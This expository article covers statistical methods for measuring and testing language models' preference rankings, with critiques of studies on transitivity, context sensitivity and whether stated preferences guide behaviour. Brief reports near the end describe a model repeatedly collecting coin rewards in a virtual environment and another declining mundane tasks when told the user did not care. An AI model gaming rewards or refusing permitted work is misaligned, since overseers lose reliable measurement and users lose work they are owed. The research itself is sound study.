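1. It starts by comparing each outcome with two others, chosen at random, and fits a Thurstonian model.
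2. It looks for pairs it hasn't yet compared that are in the closest 10% by fitted mean and in the lowest 20% by how often their outcomes have already come up.
3. It selects up to 500 of these at random. If there are too few, it loosens both limits and, if necessary, adds random pairs.
4. It collects the answers, refits the model and repeats from step 2.

The first step usually splits the outcomes into separate groups, with no comparisons between them. If every outcome has exactly two opponents, the comparisons form rings, and a random arrangement of 500 outcomes makes a single ring only about 8% of the time. The first fitted scores can't be compared across rings, so later rounds must link the rings. Mazeika and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random, but they don't say by how much.

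The final Thurstonian model has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether it predicted the language model's majority choice on random pairs kept out of the fitting. Held-out accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. On average, GPT-4o chose the same outcome in 90.3% of its answers on a pair. The random model's figure was 58.7%, which is above 50% because twenty random answers rarely split evenly.

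The accuracy score is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices broadly follow one order, but it provides little information about the order of outcomes ranked close together. Only 4% of the 124,750 pairs contain outcomes within ten places of each other, so a ranking that got all of those pairs wrong and the rest right would still score 96%.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked how much the fitted means depended on temperature and on the number of samples per prompt. Across temperatures, the means correlated at more than 0.99 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For the number of samples, they report only that GPT-4o's means were more sensitive to it than to temperature, and that going beyond ten samples in each order has "minimal impact on the resulting utilities". These findings are compatible if most of the change occurs below ten samples. But even at a correlation of 0.99, about 4.5% of pairs change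 order, or some 5,600 pairs of outcomes.

The samples also have to be independent. One user in an online discussion of the paper reported that the output distribution varied widely between rounds with the same input, particularly with several answers per request. Mazeika replied that his team had not had this problem and had requested one answer at a time.

### Rank intervals

For a rough estimate of how precisely 179,300 trials could place an outcome, suppose the 500 scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 on the log-odds scale, and a typical compared pair splits 90 to 10. Each outcome appears in about 36 pairs and so in about 717 trials, which gives its score a standard error of $1/\sqrt{717\times0.09}\approx0.12$. About 66 outcomes fall within each unit of score near the middle of the list, so a 95% interval for an outcome's rank there covers more than thirty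 places.

The bootstrap gives an interval for each option's rank without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The evaluator resamples the data with replacement, refits the utility model and records each option's rank. After a thousand repetitions, the evaluator reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each option's ranks. If the claim is meant to hold across wordings, the evaluator should resample whole wordings rather than single answers, because answers to the same wording tend to agree.

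The bootstrap fails when the answers are unanimous. Resampling ten identical answers always produces ten identical answers, so the method shows no uncertainty, although the true choice probability could be as low as 0.74. Simulating new answers from a fitted model with a small penalty on extreme scores avoids this, but the result then depends on the model. Each interval also covers only one option, so with twenty separate 95% intervals, about one would typically miss the true rank.

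An evaluator can also derive rank intervals from tests on individual pairs. In a list of 20 tasks, if three significantly beat proofreading and proofreading significantly beats nine, its rank is between 4 and 11. These intervals don't rely on a utility model and can hold for all the tasks at once, but only if the evaluator corrects the tests for the number of pairs.

### Correcting for many pairs

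If a model is indifferent between all twenty tasks, testing 190 pairs at the 5% level produces an average of up to 9.5 false preferences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false preference below 5%. For 190 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.026%.

| | One pair | 190 pairs | 124,750 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers needed | 6 | 13 | 23 |

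With the correction, detecting a choice probability of 0.6 with 80% power takes about 500 trials per pair instead of 194, less than a threefold increase. An evaluator who tests only the 19 pairs of neighbouring tasks can use a milder correction, provided they chose those pairs before seeing the data. If they used the data to identify the neighbours, they in effect searched all 190 pairs and need the full correction.

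Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false preferences among those reported. At a rate of 5%, a list of 100 significant preferences would contain, on average, no more than about five false ones. That may be acceptable for describing a model's general tendencies, but not for claiming a full order, which is false if even one pair is wrong.

### Tiers and top-k claims

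When rank intervals overlap heavily, it is better to report tiers, such as five favourite tasks, ten in the middle and five least preferred. The evaluator doesn't have to settle the order within a tier, so most of the trials can go to tasks near the boundaries. Similarly, the evaluator can report the top five tasks without ranking them.

The location of the boundary matters more than the number of tiers. If the fifth and sixth tasks split 52 to 48 and have nearly the same win rate, establishing the top five can take thousands of trials, while establishing the top four or top seven on the same list might take very few. An evaluator can use a pilot to find a wide gap, then test it with new trials. Reusing the pilot data would exaggerate the gap, because the evaluator chose it for looking wide in that data.

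If the boundary has to stay at five, the evaluator can allow some errors in the reported list. Shah and Wainwright analyse claims in which a fixed number of the reported top $k$ may be wrong. For example, the evaluator could claim that at least four of the five reported tasks are in the model's true top five. That claim is still useful, and a near-tie between the fifth and sixth tasks no longer determines how many trials are needed to support it.

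## Testing whether one ranking fits the choices

Suppose an evaluator tests three pairs from the invented list 100 times each. The model picks debugging over proofreading 80 times, proofreading over copying 80 times, and copying over debugging 78 times. No ranking describes these choices well, but a Bradley–Terry fit still produces one. It puts debugging first with 102 wins, proofreading second with 100 and copying last with 98, even though the model usually picked copying over debugging.

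When every pair has the same number of trials, the fit orders the options by their total wins. This gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that learning a single score from comparisons amounts to the same rule when the preferences depend on something missing from the data, such as who gave each answer. Wins can be totaled for any set of answers, even inconsistent ones, so the evaluator has to test separately whether the choices follow one order.

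### Counting cycles

The simplest test is to count the triads (sets of three options) whose answers form a cycle. A triad without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two, so if option $i$ beats $w_i$ of the $n-1$ others, the number of cyclic triads is

$$\binom n3-\sum_i\binom{w_i}{2}$$

If every answer is a coin flip, a quarter of triads are cyclic on average. Twenty tasks make 1,140 triads, so the expected number of cyclic triads is 285, with a standard deviation of about 15. Any count below about 256 is significantly better than chance, but a model can meet that threshold and still have more than 200 cyclic triads.

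A language model that follows one ranking also produces cycles, because its answers vary. Suppose its choices among the twenty tasks fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and it picks the higher-ranked of two neighbouring tasks in 60% of trials. With one trial per pair, about 50 triads (4.4%) will be cyclic on average, so a count of 50 is no evidence against a single ranking. To judge an observed count, the evaluator can compare it with the counts in answers simulated from the fitted utility model, using the same number of trials per pair.

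### Low cycle rates and easy pairs

Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triads from their 500 outcomes and found that more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a probability below 1% for the largest models. Rates were higher in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's choices were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. One likely reason is that two answers to the same question usually differ less in quality than outcomes such as a free kayak and an asteroid impact differ in desirability.

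A model can have a cycle rate below 1% and still choose at random on many pairs. For example, a model might always choose the higher-ranked of two outcomes when they are more than forty places apart in a ranking of 500, and choose at random when they are closer. It would choose at random on 15% of pairs, but only 0.9% of triads would be cyclic, because most random triads contain outcomes that are far apart. A utility model would predict about 92% of its choices, which is close to the 92.0% held-out accuracy for GPT-4o. Neither figure therefore rules out that GPT-4o chose at random between close outcomes, though they don't show that it did.

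In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, such as ten minutes of mild or intense happiness. The models averaged 97.3% accuracy when comparing two versions of the same outcome. They then compared each of the seven versions with the same alternative. A better version should never win less often than a worse one, but only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met that condition. The share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained to be an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

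Some of these failures are probably sampling noise. In one example, GLM-4.5 chose between human happiness and saving an alligator's life, with 20 trials for each version. If the true rate rises from 45% to 50% between two versions, the observed rate will still fall about a third of the time with 20 trials of each, and each sequence has six steps where a fall could occur. The 59.5% would be easier to interpret alongside the share that a perfectly coherent model would reach with the same number of trials. Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between settings, and Ajayi and colleagues found that models were less incoherent when they had time to reason.

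### Tests on choice probabilities

Counting cycles uses only which option won. Stronger tests also use how often it won. Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and suppose that $p(x,y)$ and $p(y,z)$ are both at least one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out three conditions on the remaining pair:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires $p(x,z)\ge\tfrac12$.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires $p(x,z)$ to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
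- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger.

The weak condition means that the majority choices form a ranking, possibly with ties. The strong condition holds whenever choice probabilities depend only on how far apart the options are on a single scale, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This is because $x$ and $z$ are at least as far apart as either is from $y$.

The triangle inequality tests a different idea, that the model draws a strict ranking at random for each trial and follows it. Any ranking with $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also has $x$ above $z$. The probability of drawing such a ranking is at least $p(x,y)+p(y,z)-1$, so

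$$p(x,y)+p(y,z)-p(x,z)\le1$$

for every ordering of the three options. With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy all these inequalities can always come from some mixture of rankings. Longer lists need further conditions.

| Debugging over proofreading | Proofreading over copying | Debugging over copying | Strong | Weak | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | holds | holds | holds |
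| 84% | 63% | 75% | fails | holds | holds |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | fails | holds | fails |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | holds |

The strong condition implies both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality, but choices can satisfy either of those two without the other. Researchers disagree about which of the two tests for transitive preferences.

### How transitive choices produce a cycle

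The last row of the table comes from a model that holds each of these rankings a third of the time:

1. debugging, proofreading, copying
2. proofreading, copying, debugging
3. copying, debugging, proofreading

Two of the three rankings put debugging above proofreading, two put proofreading above copying, and two put copying above debugging. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each choice follows a transitive ranking.

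A model whose preferences are always cyclic, but which chooses against them by mistake in a third of trials, could produce the same choice probabilities. No number of forced choices in fresh contexts can distinguish these two models.

In 1969, Amos Tversky looked for cycles in people's choices. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. From 18 people, he selected eight whose choices in a first session suggested a cycle, and had each of them choose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times. Several usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when the odds were similar, but the one with the better odds when the difference was large. Tversky concluded that their choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test, only one of the eight showed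 a significant violation.

In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommended abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of one person's transitive preferences. As the three rankings show, someone whose ranking changes from moment to moment can violate this condition without ever making an intransitive choice. In 2011 the same researchers reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and ran a new experiment in which 18 people saw each pair from sets of five options 20 times. Most of the data were consistent with a mixture of strict rankings.

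That consistency is fairly weak evidence for transitive preferences. For three options, the triangle inequalities allow two-thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, including any cycle with majorities of up to 2/3. The sample is also small, since with twenty repeats a true majority of 2/3 reaches significance at the 5% level only about 30% of the time. The dispute matters for language models because an evaluator who wants to report one ranking needs the majorities themselves to be transitive, even if a changing ranking may reasonably describe a person's moods over several sessions.

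### Positive evidence for a ranking

Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small experiment can miss violations simply because it lacks power. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and concludes that it holds only if the data reject both possible cycles in every triad.

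The threshold doesn't depend on the number of options. A longer list doesn't raise the rate of false confirmations, because a single unsettled triad prevents confirmation, but it makes a true ranking harder to confirm. In Toyoda's simulations, which used up to 15 options and 100 to 900 trials per pair, power generally increased with the number of trials and with the distance of the choice probabilities from one half.

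Confirming transitivity with 80% power for twenty tasks would take roughly 200 trials per pair, or about 40,000 in all, if the model chooses the higher-ranked of two adjacent tasks 60% of the time. This estimate uses a normal approximation. The test needs the same number of trials on every pair, so an evaluator can't apply it to a design that skips pairs.

### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues used transitivity tests to argue that language models don't choose according to a single ranking. They tested seven openly available models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four lists of 50 items. From each pair, the models chose the funnier joke, the pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in eight conditions, one for each combination of wording and option order.

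For each triad, they measured how far $p(x,z)$ fell short of the value that strong stochastic transitivity requires, then averaged this deficit over all triads. Sampling noise alone produces some deficit, so they simulated 1,000 data sets from a model with a single order and subtracted the average simulated deficit from the observed one to get the excess. They did this separately for each of the eight conditions. Each model's median excess was positive on every list shown, and every test was significant at the 5% level.

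| List | Excess deficit, in percentage points | Improvement in prediction from several orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.1 to 5.8 | small or absent |
| Self-driving dilemmas | 2.6 to 9.2 | among the largest |
| City populations | 0.02 to 6.3 | small or absent |
| Half-lives | 1.9 to 7.7 | among the largest |

The smallest excess, 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, has no practical importance. With 19,600 triads per list, a test can detect departures far too small to affect a ranking.

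Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. On each trial, it draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry scores of that ordering:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

A fifth of the pairs was held out at a time, and the predicted choice probabilities were compared with the observed ones. In most combinations of language model and list, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips.

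On the self-driving dilemmas, human answers split into three orderings. One, with a weight of 59%, prioritised children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, prioritised doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B followed a single ordering similar to the human majority's, while Gemma 3 12B's orderings had no clear interpretation.

The results for jokes don't fit the general conclusion well. Every model failed the test for a single order on jokes, yet Chawla and colleagues describe the fitted mixtures as having nearly one component. If so, something other than several distinct orderings must explain most of the poor fit. They are also inconsistent about city populations, describing those mixtures as having nearly one component in one place but reporting the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.9 orderings for four of the seven models in another.

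### Could one order still explain the choices?

Chawla and colleagues' test rules out models in which choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two options' scores. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the choices. Those models imply strong stochastic transitivity, but a Thurstonian model with a single ordering can violate it if some options' scores vary more than others'.

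Suppose debugging, proofreading and copying have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.5 for the first two and 8.5 for copying. Debugging then beats proofreading in 84% of trials and proofreading beats copying in 63%, but debugging beats copying in only 75%. This pattern, the second row of the table of conditions, violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the order of the means never changes. Such a violation therefore doesn't refute the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance.

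The city rankings show how the two explanations can overlap. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its fitted orderings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. A single ordering in which Denver has a large variance would describe the same confusion more simply. Their comparison of predictions didn't include a model with unequal variances, so it can't show whether several orderings predict better than one ordering in which some items have large variances.

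A suitable test would check moderate stochastic transitivity. A Thurstonian model with independent draws always satisfies it, because $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2}$ is never larger than $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}+\sqrt{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_z^2}$. A clear violation would therefore rule out that model, whatever its variances.

Position effects may also explain part of the deficit. In each of the eight separate conditions, the item that comes earlier in the list always appears in the same position. Suppose the list is proofreading, copying, debugging, with true scores of 0.5, 0 and 2, and the earlier task is always shown first, which adds 1 to its log-odds of being chosen. Debugging then beats proofreading in 62% of trials, proofreading beats copying in 82%, and debugging beats copying in only 73%. That last figure is 9 points below the 82%, a deficit that arises even though the choices come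 from a single ranking plus a position effect.

Pooling the two option orders removes this problem, but the pooled analysis also mixes the four wordings. The fitted mixture might then contain several orderings because the ordering changes with the wording, even if each wording has only one. Testing each wording separately, averaged over its two option orders, would avoid both problems.

The simulated baseline is an approximation because it assumes that choice probabilities depend on the difference between two options' Borda counts. Chawla and colleagues justify this assumption for scores that lie close together. When scores are more spread out, two pairs of options can have equally strong preferences but different Borda differences. In the invented list where each task is chosen over the next one down 60% of the time, the difference is about 0.051 for the two middle tasks and 0.032 for the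 top two. Choices that follow one set of scores exactly would therefore not match the baseline exactly, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result.

### A different test of the mixture

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found little support for mixtures. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, pairs of short stories about violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. They used six sets of stories, each in both option orders, which gave 60 combinations of model, set and order. They took the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer, without letting the models reason.

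The choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 36 of the 60 cases. This is far above chance, since random choices between seven options would be transitive only 0.24% of the time. A model followed one order at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 cases. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 cases, none of them from Gemini or Llama 4.

This is evidence against the mixture, but the test is strict when it uses exact probabilities. A model might pick debugging over proofreading 99% of the time, proofreading over copying 99% of the time, and debugging over copying 97% of the time. It almost always follows one order, but it would still fail the test because it breaks the triangle inequality by 0.01.

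Averaging the twelve cases for each model changed the result. Four of the five models then satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test, and their rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate cases. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact and warn evaluators against pooling cases before testing.

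The warning about averaging is more convincing for the stories than for the option orders. Reversing the options changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons, and averaging is a reasonable way to cancel a position effect. Averaging over six sets of stories, however, combines choices between different options. A model can coherently judge disloyalty less serious than unfairness when both acts are mild and more serious when both are severe, and the average would hide this real difference between contexts.

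### Why pairs alone can't reveal the orderings

Chawla and colleagues model each trial as an independent draw of a ranking, so the answers on a pair depend only on its average choice probability. Any two mixtures of rankings with the same averages therefore fit the data equally well. Suppose one language model ranks debugging over proofreading over copying half the time and reverses that order the other half, while another uses all six possible rankings equally often. Both choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, so their choices can't distinguish them from each other or from an indifferent model.

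The fitted mixture avoids some of this ambiguity by assuming that each ordering has Bradley–Terry scores and that certain scores and weights are more likely than others. In simulations where those assumptions were true, it recovered a single ordering almost perfectly and five orderings with a correlation of 0.95 between true and estimated scores. It failed when there were many similar orderings or when most choices were coin flips. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, and that no independent evidence confirms the orderings it found.

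*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a Thurstonian-style model in which the options' random values can be correlated, so that when the value of debugging is high, the value of proofreading may tend to be high too. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same choice probabilities for every pair. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations.

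Asking for the best of three options solves the problem in their model. Whenever $y$ ranks above $z$, either $y$ is the best of the three or $x$ ranks above both. Subtracting the probability that $y$ is the best of the three from the probability that $y$ beats $z$ therefore leaves the probability of the complete ranking $x$, $y$, $z$:

$$P(x\succ y\succ z)=P(y\succ z)-P(y\text{ is the best of the three})$$

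In the example of the two mixtures, the model with two opposite rankings never picks proofreading as the best of three, while the model with six rankings picks it a third of the time. If the model never picks proofreading in eight three-way trials, that is enough to reject the equal mixture of six rankings at the 5% level.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of three-way trials that, for long lists, grows roughly with the square of the number of options. That number becomes enormous if some orders of three options are rare. Their proof also doesn't extend to arbitrary mixtures of rankings. With four options, for example, an equal mix of the rankings ABCD and BADC gives the same answers, in the same proportions, to every two-way and three-way question as an equal mix of ABDC and BACD. The method also assumes that adding a third option doesn't change how the model compares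 the other two. Anyone evaluating a language model would have to check this.

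## Checking the ranking in other contexts and in action

Suppose an evaluator has ranked the twenty invented tasks from thousands of answers to a question asked on its own. A company wants to know whether the model would still choose debugging over copying when it works as a coding assistant, or halfway through a long conversation about invoices. More answers to the same question can't settle this, because they all come from one context. The evaluator has to sample different contexts, and also different kinds of behaviour to find out whether the ranking guides the model's actions.

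The design-effect formula for wordings also applies to contexts, so if choices vary much between contexts, repeating trials within one context soon adds very little. The rule of three applies too. If the evaluator draws 30 contexts at random and debugging beats copying in all of them, the order could still reverse in nearly 10% of contexts. If the order reverses in one of the 30, that upper limit rises to about 15%. With only five contexts and no reversals, the limit is 45%.

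These limits hold only if the evaluator draws the contexts at random from the ones that matter, for example from records of how people use the model. Each context also needs enough trials to show which task wins there. Twelve trials are plenty if the model picks one task 90% of the time. If it picks that task only 60% of the time, the other task wins most of the twelve trials about 16% of the time, so the order would appear to reverse by chance in about five of the 30 contexts.

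### Choices inside a larger task

In the largest test of context so far, Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices across five contexts. They asked models to reason towards each choice as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also asked the question on its own. In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. Each model answered 126,000 prompts.

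Choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of 300 comparisons, which covered every pair of contexts for each model and trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, with 15. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same test found significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts, 3 of 30 between paraphrases and 8 of 150 between temperatures. About 8 in 150 would be significant by chance at the 5% level, so temperature had no detectable effect.

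Each comparison rests on thousands of choices, so even a small difference can be statistically significant. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries better shows how large a difference is. Between contexts, that gap changed by an average of 1.9 places in a list of 15 on the subjective traits, and by 0.4 places on the two factual traits.

In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted and a nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues tested all 1,225 pairs twenty times in each context. The rankings from different contexts were highly correlated (0.96 on average), but about 9% of pairs changed order, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Some reversals matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death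 for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when answering the bare question or writing for a newspaper or Reddit.

The contexts also changed how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that gap is noise, since five imprecise estimates would differ even if the true rate were the same in every context.

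According to Trhlik and colleagues, the fitted scores in Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* stayed coherent when unrelated text came before the question. This seems to point the other way, but unrelated text gives the model no reason to choose differently, whereas a Reddit post's audience and style might. Adding unrelated text tests whether a model is easily distracted. An evaluator who wants to know where a ranking breaks down should choose contexts that could plausibly change the answer.

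The model's own preference may not be what changes, though. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open and argue that it doesn't affect their conclusion. They are right if the goal is to predict what the model will write, but the question matters for a claim about what the model itself prefers. Using the bare question doesn't avoid the problem. All five models favoured richer countries more under the bare question than on average across contexts, so its results don't represent the average context.

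System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, can also change a model's choices. Some tell the model whom to represent. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 personas with stated priorities and found that the models' choices broadly followed those priorities. Such a change shows that the model follows instructions, so it doesn't count against the original ranking.

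Changes unrelated to the question are more troubling. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave four models a questionnaire about wellbeing, then repeated it with irrelevant additions, such as a system prompt telling the model that it disliked cats or a request for a flower emoji after every word. The additions generally changed the answers. The models rated statements rather than choosing between options, so this is only indirect evidence about rankings.

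### Long answers and concrete scenarios

A ranking from one-letter answers may not match the priorities in a model's longer writing. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on five small open models with 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should reveal her health status. Each choice added points to the values it favoured, such as honesty for disclosure or privacy for silence, and these points gave the first ranking. The models then wrote five, ten or twenty arguments about each dilemma, putting the values they preferred first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and the average position of each value gave a second ranking.

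The two rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from five arguments also poorly matched those from ten or twenty. Training the models as assistants improved the match a little.

A weak correlation between two rankings can have a duller explanation, which is that one of them is noisy. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the correlations each ranking would have with a fresh repeat of itself, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

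With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, two measured rankings would correlate at only 0.63 even if the underlying preferences were identical. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers ten times and found that OLMo's rankings varied a lot between repeats, which they suggest may explain its poor match with the short answers. An evaluator should therefore repeat each measurement before concluding that the short and long answers disagree. The models tested are now old and had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current ones.

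In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared general principles with choices in particular scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten paraphrases, and then put the model in situations that called for the same principle. The rate at which the model followed a principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it answered 84% of the general questions neutrally.

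These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five, then refused to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone could consistently accept one death and reject two. In another pair, the general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the scenario is about which partner the model would like if it were Peter or Kate. The two answers needn't agree, because only the first is about people in general. Small samples also add to the apparent gap. If a model's true rate were 50% in both settings, two sets of ten answers would still differ by 18 percentage points on average.

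Gu and colleagues call the choices a model makes in scenarios revealed preferences, but the model still only names an option. None of these experiments shows whether the model would act on its choice.

### Rooms, fees and rewards

Tagliabue and Dung built a virtual environment where choices had consequences. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three prompts, and picked out the most frequent themes. Each model could then move between four rooms of letters and reply to the ones it opened. One room held letters on its favourite themes, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model.

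Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, entry was free. In the second, the model had a budget of 200 coins, and entering a room cost 20 for the favourite themes, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the third, entering a room earned 2 coins for the favourite themes and 20 for criticism. The fees and rewards started after the model had read four letters.

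The table gives the average number of letters read per session, with favourite themes first and criticism second.

| Model | Free entry | Entry fees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

When entry was free, the stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted what they read, but Sonnet 3.7's did not. Rewards shifted both Sonnet models' reading towards the criticism, while Opus 4 still read slightly more about its favourite themes.

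Each of the ten sessions counts as one observation, because a model's choice of letter depends on what it has already read in that session. Ten sessions can be enough to detect a strong effect. Opus 4 went to its favourite themes first in nine of the ten free sessions. A model choosing among the four rooms at random would do so in nine or more sessions about three times in 100,000. Sonnet 3.7 went to its favourite themes first in four sessions, and random choice would produce four or more 22% of the time.

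The results with fees and rewards are harder to interpret. A model that had paid once could stay in the room and keep reading, but Sonnet 4 did not understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. Tagliabue and Dung also never said what the coins were for. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per session, which may reflect a tendency to collect points rather than a weak preference for its favourite themes.

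### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted a ranking of each model's preferences in four domains: lives saved across religions, across nationalities and across animal species, and political policies. All 28 rankings passed the 0.85 threshold for held-out accuracy, averaging 0.944.

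The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one when promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

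Across 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant effect. No effect appeared when the two outcomes were further apart in the model's ranking, or when the models could reason before writing essays.

A null result like this means little unless the same test can detect other effects, so Zhou and Ackerman ran three comparisons to check.

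| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed text |
|---|---|
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund something harmful, compared with no promise | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference. The overall interval makes an average effect of more than about four percentage points unlikely. The results for each combination of model and task are weaker evidence. Each combination had about 300 comparisons, enough to detect a win rate of about 61% with 80% power after correction for 28 tests, so the experiment could miss a modest effect for one model on one task.

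The result for harmful outcomes complicates the conclusion that ranked preferences don't motivate the models. The models wrote worse when promised a harmful outcome, so consequences can affect quality. For these outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, without first checking where each model would rank them. Most outcomes in the main test were good, such as saving people or pandas. The models may respond to whether an outcome is good or harmful but treat all good causes alike, even though they rank them consistently when forced to choose.

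Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Preferences could affect persistence without affecting essay quality, so an experiment on one can't replace an experiment on the other, however many trials it includes.

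### Reported preferences and chosen tasks

Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems, ran a test closer to the invented example, comparing the tasks that Claude Mythos Preview said it preferred with the tasks it chose. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its reports were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. In Anthropic's own paired comparisons, which *Task Preferences* summarises, the model favoured difficult tasks, in line with its reported preference for complex ones.

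Eleos also looked at writing in "corporate positivity-speak". The model did this without protest when instructed, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It didn't do this with other mundane tasks. Compliance with an instruction can therefore hide a reluctance that appears when the model is free to decline. The summary doesn't give the number of trials or the strength of the correlation, and Eleos tested two intermediate versions of the model, not the final one.

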